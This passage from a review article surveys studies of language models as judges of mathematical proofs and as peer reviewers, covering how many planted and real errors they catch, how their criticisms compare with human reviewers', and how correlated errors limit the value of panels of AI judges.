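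Across twelve such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 faulty proofs, compared with only 108 for the most sceptical prompt alone. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the reference errors, and people checked just 15 of its annotations. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently find more errors than any one prompt brought out, so a prompt can affect more than the threshold for rejecting a proof. However, individual prompts also led it to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

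In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 mathematics problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses rather than competitions. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them. The acceptance rates below for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are derived from the other published figures.

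| Judge | All proofs passed | Correct proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Ability | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 62.0% | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 87.7% | 60.4% | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 25.2% | 1.3 | +1.3 |

All three were lenient. Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same two rates as the typical Singapore judge and passed about three quarters of the faulty proofs. Its ability was only slightly below DeepSeek-V3's, so the two differed mainly in their thresholds for passing a proof. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but this was partly because the faulty proofs it passed offset the valid proofs it failed.

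The lean also depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 and Grok 4's 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this strictness to the models requiring derivations for standard steps that experts accept without one. Correcting for a judge's average lean could therefore make its grades less accurate in some fields.

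Presentation may explain some of the leniency. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Human graders took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof skipped a central derivation or made an assumption the problem did not allow, such as that a graph was finite, whereas the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure.

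More specific grading instructions made little difference here, in contrast to the code studies. When the rubric explicitly penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.69 under the ordinary rubric. The experts had graded by the ordinary rubric, so these correlations do not show how well the judge followed the stricter rules.

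### Research-level lemmas

Judges of research mathematics can be much stricter. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) took lemmas, the smaller results that support a paper's main theorem, from recent mathematics preprints. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each tried to prove about 240 of these lemmas and judged its own proofs. GPT-5 passed 12.3% of its proofs, Gemini 7% and DeepSeek 11.9%. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the passed proofs and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's, 67% of Gemini's and 80% of DeepSeek's.

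The pool probably contained few correct proofs, so the judges must have rejected the great majority of faulty ones to reach those confirmation rates. If 10% of the proofs were correct, only about 12% of the proofs passed by a judge with the typical Singapore rates would be correct. The experts reviewed only proofs that had passed, so the number of correct proofs that the judges rejected is unknown. With 10 to 20 reviewed proofs per model, the differences between the three models could be due to chance.

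The threshold for passing a proof still varies widely between newer models. In a later round, GPT-5.5 wrote proofs for 120 lemmas from April 2026, and three models, including GPT-5.5 itself, judged them. GPT-5.5 passed 49, DeepSeek-R1 passed 62 and Gemini 3.1 passed 79. This round had no expert grades, so we can't tell which judge was most accurate.

Step-by-step judging also lowered the pass rate here, as expected. In February 2026, GPT-5 passed 29.6% of its own proofs when it judged each one as a whole, but 15% when every step had to pass. Peyronnet and colleagues consider the step-by-step method too strict, because the judges rejected proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore.

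### What a reference solution changes

A judge given a reference solution may still grade proofs unfairly. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct solutions that should lower the score by a certain number of points out of seven. Two experts then graded each solution. The team measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

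The two experts' agreement was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the points for each part. With only the problem and the solution to be graded, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material. They often could not follow the reference solution and made false statements.

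Most of the four models the team examined in detail were still lenient when given the reference solution and marking scheme. The team next had the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were, focusing more on the grades that looked most promising.

| Judge, with reference solution | Agreement, one grading | Average error, one grading | Agreement, arguing for every grade | Average error, arguing for every grade |
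|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 points | 0.66 | −0.60 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Having the judge argue for every grade improved agreement for all four models and removed most of the leniency in Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3.5-27B went from lenient to strict. The procedure needs a reference solution, so it can't be used on a new theorem.

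A reference can reverse a judge's lean. Qwen3.5-27B, run without extended reasoning, graded a larger set of solutions in which another model had inserted errors. Its grades were 1.54 points too high with the reference material and 3.40 points too low without it. Ospanov and colleagues then trained it on similar examples. This nearly removed the lean without a reference, shrinking the average error to 0.21 points, but agreement with the correct grades was still only 0.06, so the model could hardly tell good solutions from bad ones.

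## How many of the real problems does one model find?

A correct verdict of "reject" is of little use to an author unless the review also identifies the paper's faults. Researchers measure how many of those faults a review identifies either by planting errors in a sound paper or by comparing the review with human reviewers' criticisms.

Most planted errors are changes to a sentence or an equation, such as a wrong sign. A lack of novelty or a poor choice of experiment is much harder to plant.

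Human reviewers' criticisms cover novelty and significance, but they also include matters of taste. Whether the test uses planted errors or reviewers' criticisms, a model gets no credit for finding a real fault that nobody planted or noticed.

### Errors planted in recent papers

The most detailed test with planted errors is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026). It used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. A language model made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy contained four errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and a category called general issues. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in all.

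One subtle citation error changed 14.3%, a figure quoted from another paper, to 16.5%. A clear mathematical error replaced a sum with a product. A blatant numerical error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140 but left it as 14 in the body of the paper.

Three models then wrote referee reports without tools. Their one-sentence prompt asked only for a report like a journal referee's. A panel of three other models decided which errors each report had identified. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions on one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had given credit for an error that the researcher thought the report had missed.

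| Model | Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| | Machine learning | 28.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| | Machine learning | 13.3% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
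| | Machine learning | 0.0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 11.1% |

The totals have a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points either way, so the gaps between the models are far too large to be due to chance. Depending on the model, a single reviewer can find most of these errors or hardly any. Training a model on human reviews does not guarantee that it will find many errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found under 2% of the errors in either field.

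GPT-5.5 and Claude were weakest on citations in both fields, and Gemini found almost none of the citation errors. This is expected, because many of these errors can be found only by opening the cited paper, which the models could not do.

Detection rates generally rose with the severity of the error. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and all of the blatant ones. Nine reviewing systems, some with longer prompts or tools, found on average 21.5% of the subtle citation errors in machine learning and 51.9% of the blatant ones. In astrophysics, they found 8.7% of the subtle citation errors and only 24.3% of the blatant ones, so they usually missed even a reversed conclusion.

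General issues did not follow this pattern. In machine learning, the systems found 71.1% of subtle issues, 45.2% of clear ones and 80.7% of blatant ones. Subtle issues included typos and repeated words, while clear ones included methods that contradicted the results and appeals to evidence that the paper never presented. If a model catches a spelling mistake, that is therefore little evidence that it checked the argument.

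### What the prompt asked for

Zubeldia and colleagues repeated the test with two longer prompts. One had 471 words and was mainly a list of four things to check, with a brief example of each. The four checks were whether the cited papers support the claims, whether the numbers agree, whether the mathematics is correct and whether the paper is logically consistent. The other prompt had 5,946 words and gave detailed instructions for each kind of check.

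| Model | Field | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| | Machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| | Machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| | Machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

The largest gain was 40 percentage points, for Gemini on machine learning, while GPT-5.5 gained less than one point from the longest prompt on astrophysics. In most cases the 471-word prompt produced most of the improvement. It raised Gemini's detection of mathematical errors in machine-learning papers from 11.1% to 80.0%. Gemini could already check the equations, but it seldom did so when asked for a referee report. A narrow review can therefore result from the user's request as well as from limits in the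 model's ability to find problems.

These gains probably overstate what a longer prompt would do in ordinary use, because the prompts named the kinds of error the researchers had planted, and a user doesn't know in advance where a paper's faults are. The 471-word prompt also led to many more false alarms in astrophysics. Telling a model to look for some faults may make it miss others. In astrophysics, the same prompt lowered Gemini's detection of general issues from 26.7% to 11.1%, although GPT-5.5's rose slightly.

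The prompt also affected whether a model used its tools. The team tested Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that could run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it just read the astrophysics papers and replied. It found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the longest prompt, it wrote 21 substantial Python scripts to check the papers and found 61.0%, but it never downloaded a cited paper and found only 26.7% of the citation errors.

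The share of errors a model finds also depends on its familiarity with the field. With the longest prompt, GPT-5.5 found 57.8% of the citation errors in machine learning but 18.2% in astrophysics. General knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seemed better. Most tests of AI reviewers use machine-learning papers, so their results may overstate how well the reviewers perform in other fields.

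### Errors that break the argument

A model can notice that 14 has been changed to 140 without understanding much of the paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. If the model that planted an error could find it again, the team discarded that error. About a third of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's passed this and the other checks. The final set has 713 altered papers with one error each, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

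Five models searched these papers in late 2025. Their prompt was to look for errors instead of writing a general review, because Liu and Shah found in 2023 that GPT-4 did better that way. Each model could list up to ten suspect passages, with the most serious first.

| Model | Passages usually listed | Error found in first passage | In first three | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
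| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4 or 5 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from listing more passages, since after three passages it was only a few points ahead. Its ranking was better than chance, but not by much. If nine passages were in random order and one was right, it would come first a ninth of the time. That would put the error first in about 4% of papers, and the actual figure was 9%. An author who reads only the first few passages would miss most of the errors that GPT-5 found.

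The figures are low partly because the team deliberately removed the easy errors. In the final test, GPT-5 still found 30.9% of the errors that it had written itself and then missed during the filtering. The two attempts are not strictly comparable, because the final test used PDFs instead of source files and was more lenient about what counted as finding an error. But a model probably doesn't find everything it can in a single attempt.

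In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (August 2025), Dycke and Gurevych tested whether faulty reasoning changes a review at all. They had GPT-4o-mini edit 133 accepted AI papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions, or the conclusions no longer supported the main finding. For example, one edit changed a claim to outperform two particular kinds of model into a claim to outperform all existing models. Other copies of the papers had only harmless changes to spelling, grammar, phrasing or layout.

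Twelve automatic reviewers, most of them built on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed every version. The researchers recorded the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. The faulty reasoning did not change any of these significantly more than the harmless edits did for any of the twelve reviewers. To test these measures, the researchers made up reviews that always mentioned the planted flaw and gave a lower score, and all three measures detected the difference.

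Despite this result, some reviews may have mentioned the flaws, because the method measures average changes. A review that dropped one comment about soundness and added another about the planted flaw would look unchanged. The reviews were also unstable, which could hide a small reaction to the flaw. Depending on the reviewer, reviews of the original paper and of a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their points. The models are also old by now. The systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested in 2026 found 41% to 45% of the clear general issues, which include some similar inconsistencies.

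### Planted errors and real mistakes

Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues tested the same reviewing systems on both. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. To measure how serious each contradiction was, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro map the paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The fewer links between the altered statement and a main claim, the more serious they considered the contradiction.

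The team's own system did best. In this test it used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which outlined the paper, reread it in detail while taking notes, and then wrote a review. It wrote four reviews of each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if it appeared in any of them. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system, but fewer of those further from the main claims. Some of this lead came from the choice of model, because an older system also improved considerably when the team switched it to Claude. The repeated reading added another large gain, so one model can cover more when it has to understand the paper before criticising it.

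The team then tested the systems on papers that their authors had withdrawn after discovering an error. The same system's reviews identified the error given as the reason for withdrawal in only 16.1% of cases. Under a looser rule that also counted similar concerns, the rate was 26.1%. The other systems' rates were 2.4% to 9.0% under the strict rule.

Teo and colleagues offer two explanations. The planted contradictions may be easier to spot, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 fitted badly with the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the designers of these systems had machine-learning papers in mind. Some authors also gave only vague reasons for withdrawing. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The review had called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing, but the strict rule counted this as a miss. The true rate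 is uncertain, but even under the looser rule the best system missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

None of these four studies gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so it's unclear whether a person would do better. Xi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experts missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

### Compared with what human reviewers raised

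*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) compared AI reviews with human reviews of 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The models read the original submissions, because later versions may have fixed what the human reviewers criticised. GPT-5.5 then split every review into separate points, rated how serious each criticism was and matched criticisms that made the same point.

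| Human criticism | Number | Raised by GPT-5 | Raised by Qwen3-VL | Raised by Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 46% | 26% | 22% |
| Recommended | 1,536 | 34% | 22% | 23% |
| Minor | 382 | 12% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-5 was most likely to raise the criticisms rated most important, which is evidence against the view that AI reviewers notice only superficial problems. However, GPT-5.5 assigned those ratings, not the human reviewers, and it worked from the text of the review without seeing the paper.

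GPT-5 also raised far more points, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for a human review. To adjust for this, the researchers took the average number of weaknesses that one human reviewer had raised for a paper, then calculated the average coverage of every possible selection of that many weaknesses from the AI review. For example, if an AI review lists 30 weaknesses and a human reviewer raises 10 on average, a human criticism that matches just one of the 30 is covered by a third of the selections.

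After this adjustment, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as a human reviewer's. Most of its lead had come from making more points, each of which somebody has to read and check. But the adjustment may be too harsh, because a model with room for only ten points would try to choose the best ones. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied had to choose in this way. They averaged 4.2 criticisms per paper, compared with 8.8 for a human reviewer, yet one AI reviewer still raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did.

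Coverage also depended on where the papers came from. Without the adjustment for length, GPT-5 covered 52% of the human criticisms at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*. One human reviewer's coverage of the others' criticisms also fell, from 27% to 14%, so GPT-5 covered about twice as much as a human reviewer at both venues. Measured coverage also depends heavily on the matching method. It averaged 37% when GPT-5.5 matched the criticisms, but 13% when a program looked only for shared words.

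### What one model tends to leave out

A review can cover a reasonable share of the criticisms and still neglect a whole type of problem. Fichtl and colleagues grouped reviewers' requested changes by type.

| Requested change | Human reviewers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| New experiment | 21% | 31% |
| New analysis | 15% | 30% |
| Clarification | 40% | 28% |
| Rewriting | 16% | 5% |
| More citations | 4% | 0% |

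Most of the requests in GPT-5's reviews were for more work. Human reviews had a larger share of requests for a clearer explanation, but GPT-5's reviews contained several times as many requests overall, so they probably included at least as many requests for clarification.

The lack of comments about missing citations is harder to explain by length, but the set-up contributed to it. The models could not search the web, and the researchers had removed the reference lists from the *Nature Communications* papers and 16 of the ICLR papers. The low detection rates for planted citation errors are better evidence of a weakness with citations, because the models tested on those errors had the complete paper.

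Some evidence suggests that models also neglect novelty. Teo and colleagues used a model to label the topic of each criticism. Human reviewers concentrated on novelty and clarity, while GPT-5.1 and the team's own system concentrated on validity. The team's system could search the web in this test, so lack of access to earlier work cannot be the only reason. Xi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, which also found that AI reviews focus on technical validity and overlook novelty.

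But the size of the difference varies by model. The researchers compared the mix of topics in AI and human criticisms on a scale where 0 means an identical mix. GPT-5.1 scored 0.49, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.09. Neglect of novelty therefore probably depends on the model and prompt, and a user could try asking about novelty directly.

The evidence on how well AI reviewers know a research field's conventions comes from the written comments of the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues. A poor grasp of a subfield's usual methods was one of three weaknesses behind most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, along with losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. These comments concern incorrect criticisms rather than missed problems. A reviewer that objects to a standard procedure may well also fail to notice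 when authors depart from one, but the comments don't show how often that happens.

Losing track of long papers would reduce coverage more directly. Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers of up to 20 pages, so their detection rates may be too high for longer ones. Their study also left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and the significance of the work, because these seldom have a clear right answer. GPT-5's many suggestions for new experiments show that a model will comment on such matters when the task allows it, but they don't show that it suggests the experiments a paper most needs.

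## Do more runs or more models bring new perspectives?

When an AI review leaves things out, a second review from the same model or a different one helps only if it raises points the first one missed.

### Three AI reviewers and three human reviewers

The most direct evidence comes from the study by Kim and colleagues in which scientists rated human and AI criticisms of 82 *Nature*-family papers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed every paper once, using the manuscript as it stood before peer review, with the same prompt and limit of five criticisms. The human criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviews, with up to three reviewers per paper.

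The team then compared about 65,000 pairs of criticisms of the same paper, using GPT-5.4 to label whether both criticisms in a pair made the same point about the same part of the paper. These labels matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the team corrected the results for the model's known error rates.

| Who wrote the two criticisms | Pairs making the same criticism | 95% interval |
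|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

These percentages look low because they count every possible pairing. Two reviewers who make nine points each form 81 pairs. If two of those pairs match, the overlap is only 2.5%, but the second reviewer has covered two of the first reviewer's nine points, or 22%. Two humans can therefore overlap by only about 3% even though one covers about a quarter of the other's points. A single AI reviewer also covers about a quarter of a human's points, so it is no narrower than another human.

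The AI reviews had more in common than the human reviews, even though they were half as long. Two AI reviews of average length form about 18 pairs of points, of which nearly four match, while two human reviews of average length form about 77 pairs, of which two or three match. The whole difference therefore can't come from the fact that the AI reviewers had to pick their most important points, although short lists of important points might overlap more than long lists.

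The figure for human overlap is uncertain. In the test, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs of different criticisms, an error rate as large as the human overlap, and none of the test pairs came from two humans. Still, the top of the human range is well below the bottom of the AI range.

A panel of AI reviewers is therefore narrower than a panel of humans. On the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, the three humans made an average of 25.8 points per paper, 11.5 of which were raised by only one of them. The three AI reviewers made 12.7 points, 3.1 of which were raised by only one. The limit of five points lowers both AI figures, but the share of points raised by only one reviewer was also lower for the AI reviewers, at 24% compared with 45% for the humans. In 28 of their 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, the scientists complained that the three reviewers were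 redundant.

By contrast, an AI reviewer can add new points to a human panel. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing that any human had raised. The scientists rated 48.1% of these as correct, significant and well supported, not far below the 54.8% for points that a human had also raised. When the team replaced one of three humans with an AI reviewer, the panel still produced 3.9 points per paper that met all three standards and came from only one reviewer, compared with 1.8 for a panel of three AI reviewers.

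Letting the first AI reviewer make more points might also provide some of what a second one adds. Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to fifteen in a benchmark they built from 78 of the papers. It then made 7.4 points per paper instead of 3.6, and its coverage of the best human criticisms rose from 26.6% to 42.3%.

### Why three reviewers cover less than expected

If one AI reviewer covers 26.9% of a human's points, it misses 73.1%. If three AI reviewers missed points independently, all three would miss 39% of the points (0.731³), and together they would cover about 61%. Kim and colleagues found that three AI reviewers together covered 46.3% (95% interval 39.4% to 53.9%).

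One explanation is that the models share blind spots, such as a convention in a subfield that none of them knows. Another is that some points are simply much easier to notice than others. Suppose that each AI reviewer has a 60% chance of raising any of the easier 40% of points, and a 5% chance of raising any of the others. One reviewer would then cover

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 27%,

and three would cover

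0.4 × (1 − 0.40³) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 46%.

These figures almost exactly match the observed ones, even though the three reviewers in this example choose independently for each point. The shortfall alone therefore does not prove shared blind spots.

The two explanations predict different coverage for larger panels. In the example, ten reviewers would cover about 64% of the points. If the models could not find anything the first three missed, ten would still cover only 46%. Kim and colleagues used three models, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

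For 83.0% of the human points, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper. Much of the gap therefore comes from human and AI reviewers finding different problems with the same figure, method or claim, rather than from the AI reviewers failing to examine it.

### Similar wording across thousands of reviews

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, looked for uniformity on a much larger scale, across all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. An AI-text detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The team converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar subjects and language. They then measured how similar the embeddings were for reviews of different papers, with 1 as the maximum.

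Fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference was 0.29 times the typical spread of the values (Cohen's *d*). If the values follow bell curves, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The gap was much larger in a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews (*d* = 1.47).

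The two values of *d* are not directly comparable, because the first is for reviews of different papers and the second is for reviews of the same paper. The simulation also averaged the similarities for each paper first, which reduces their spread and so raises *d*. But the gap in the simulation was large for different papers too. The average similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1's reviews and 0.553 for Claude's, compared with 0.470 for the human reviews.

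Much of this probably comes from the prompt, which was the same for all the simulated reviewers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The people who used AI to review for ICLR presumably chose different models and prompts. Some of the reviews in the comparison group also had AI assistance, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A conference that ran one AI reviewer on every submission would probably get results closer to the simulation's.

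Embeddings are a rough tool for this question. As Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, two reviews can make different criticisms in similar language, or similar criticisms in different language. Kim and colleagues tested two embedding models on 164 pairs. The models correctly classified the criticisms as matching or different in 77.4% and 80.5% of cases, compared with 57% for answering "different" every time. An embedding of a whole review combines many criticisms, so it may be even less informative.

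Standard summaries and praise don't fully explain the similarity, because *d* rose to 0.35 in the real reviews and 1.93 in the simulation when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. This is good evidence that AI reviews are more uniform in style and subject, but Kim and colleagues' comparison of individual criticisms is better evidence about what an author would learn from a second review.

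### How many votes is a panel worth?

When a panel gives verdicts instead of written criticisms, its value depends on whether its members make mistakes on the same items. Suppose there are *K* judges, each with errors of variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the judges err independently. If it is 1, they always err together. The variance of the panel's average error is

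σ² × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*.

For *n* independent judges, it would be σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1 / ρ, which is 2 here.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

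The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

To test whether uneven difficulty explains the shortfall, Kohli also grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. This suggests that the models have much in common beyond finding the same items hard. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a model. A sentence that is easy for people but misleads every model could be called either a difficult item for models or a shared blind spot.

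On this and two similar data sets, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people. Kohli's human estimate is less certain than the one for models because it assumes that people are interchangeable. All three data sets consist of short classification tasks, and correlations might differ when judges review code or long papers.

### Asking the same judge again

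Running one model several times is the easiest way to form a panel, but the votes are even less independent than votes from different models. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues had single models vote repeatedly on LLMBar, the set of deliberately difficult pairs, using a setting that made the answers more random. The effective votes below come from applying the formula to their correlations.

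| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five votes by one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Five votes by one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because majority voting helps only when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If the five votes had been independent and each right 46.3% of the time, the majority would have been right only about 43% of the time.

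Predictions of the juries' accuracy provide better evidence. Those that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. Those that used the measured correlation were typically off by less than one point. This second method assumes that each item has its own probability of being judged correctly. With correlations this high, that probability is close to 0% or 100% for most items, so more votes can reduce random variation but cannot correct the judge on items it consistently gets wrong.

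How much a judge's verdicts vary randomly between runs depends on the model and the items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same pair. The medians for the two judges were lower, at 4% and 6%, but the rate was above 20% for eight of the 29 pairs. It took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

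These figures are high partly because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and varied their order between runs. Some of the changes may therefore come from position bias. Both judges are also old, small models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how often newer judges agreed with their own majority verdict on two standard sets of comparisons, and includes GPT-4o-mini for reference.

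| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 98.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was much more consistent here than in Yagubyan's test, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters a great deal.

Turning off the deliberate randomness does not make a judge fully consistent either. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times at the least random setting. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, two runs picked at random would disagree about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run, so repetition mainly helped identify the close calls. Yagubyan mentions technical causes such as rounding and the way a provider groups requests.

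All of these tests measured verdicts, and written criticisms may change more from run to run. In the planted-error test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 found some errors it had missed in an earlier search. A second review by the same model may therefore raise new points even if its recommendation stays the same. Kim and colleagues had each model review each paper only once, so they could not test whether repeat reviews raise new points.

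### Does a model from another company help?

People often choose judges from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this in November on 15 open models from five families. Two models judged the same factual claims, and the team counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

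*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If an equally good model from another family replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.26, this rate falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%, almost as high as with the original pair.

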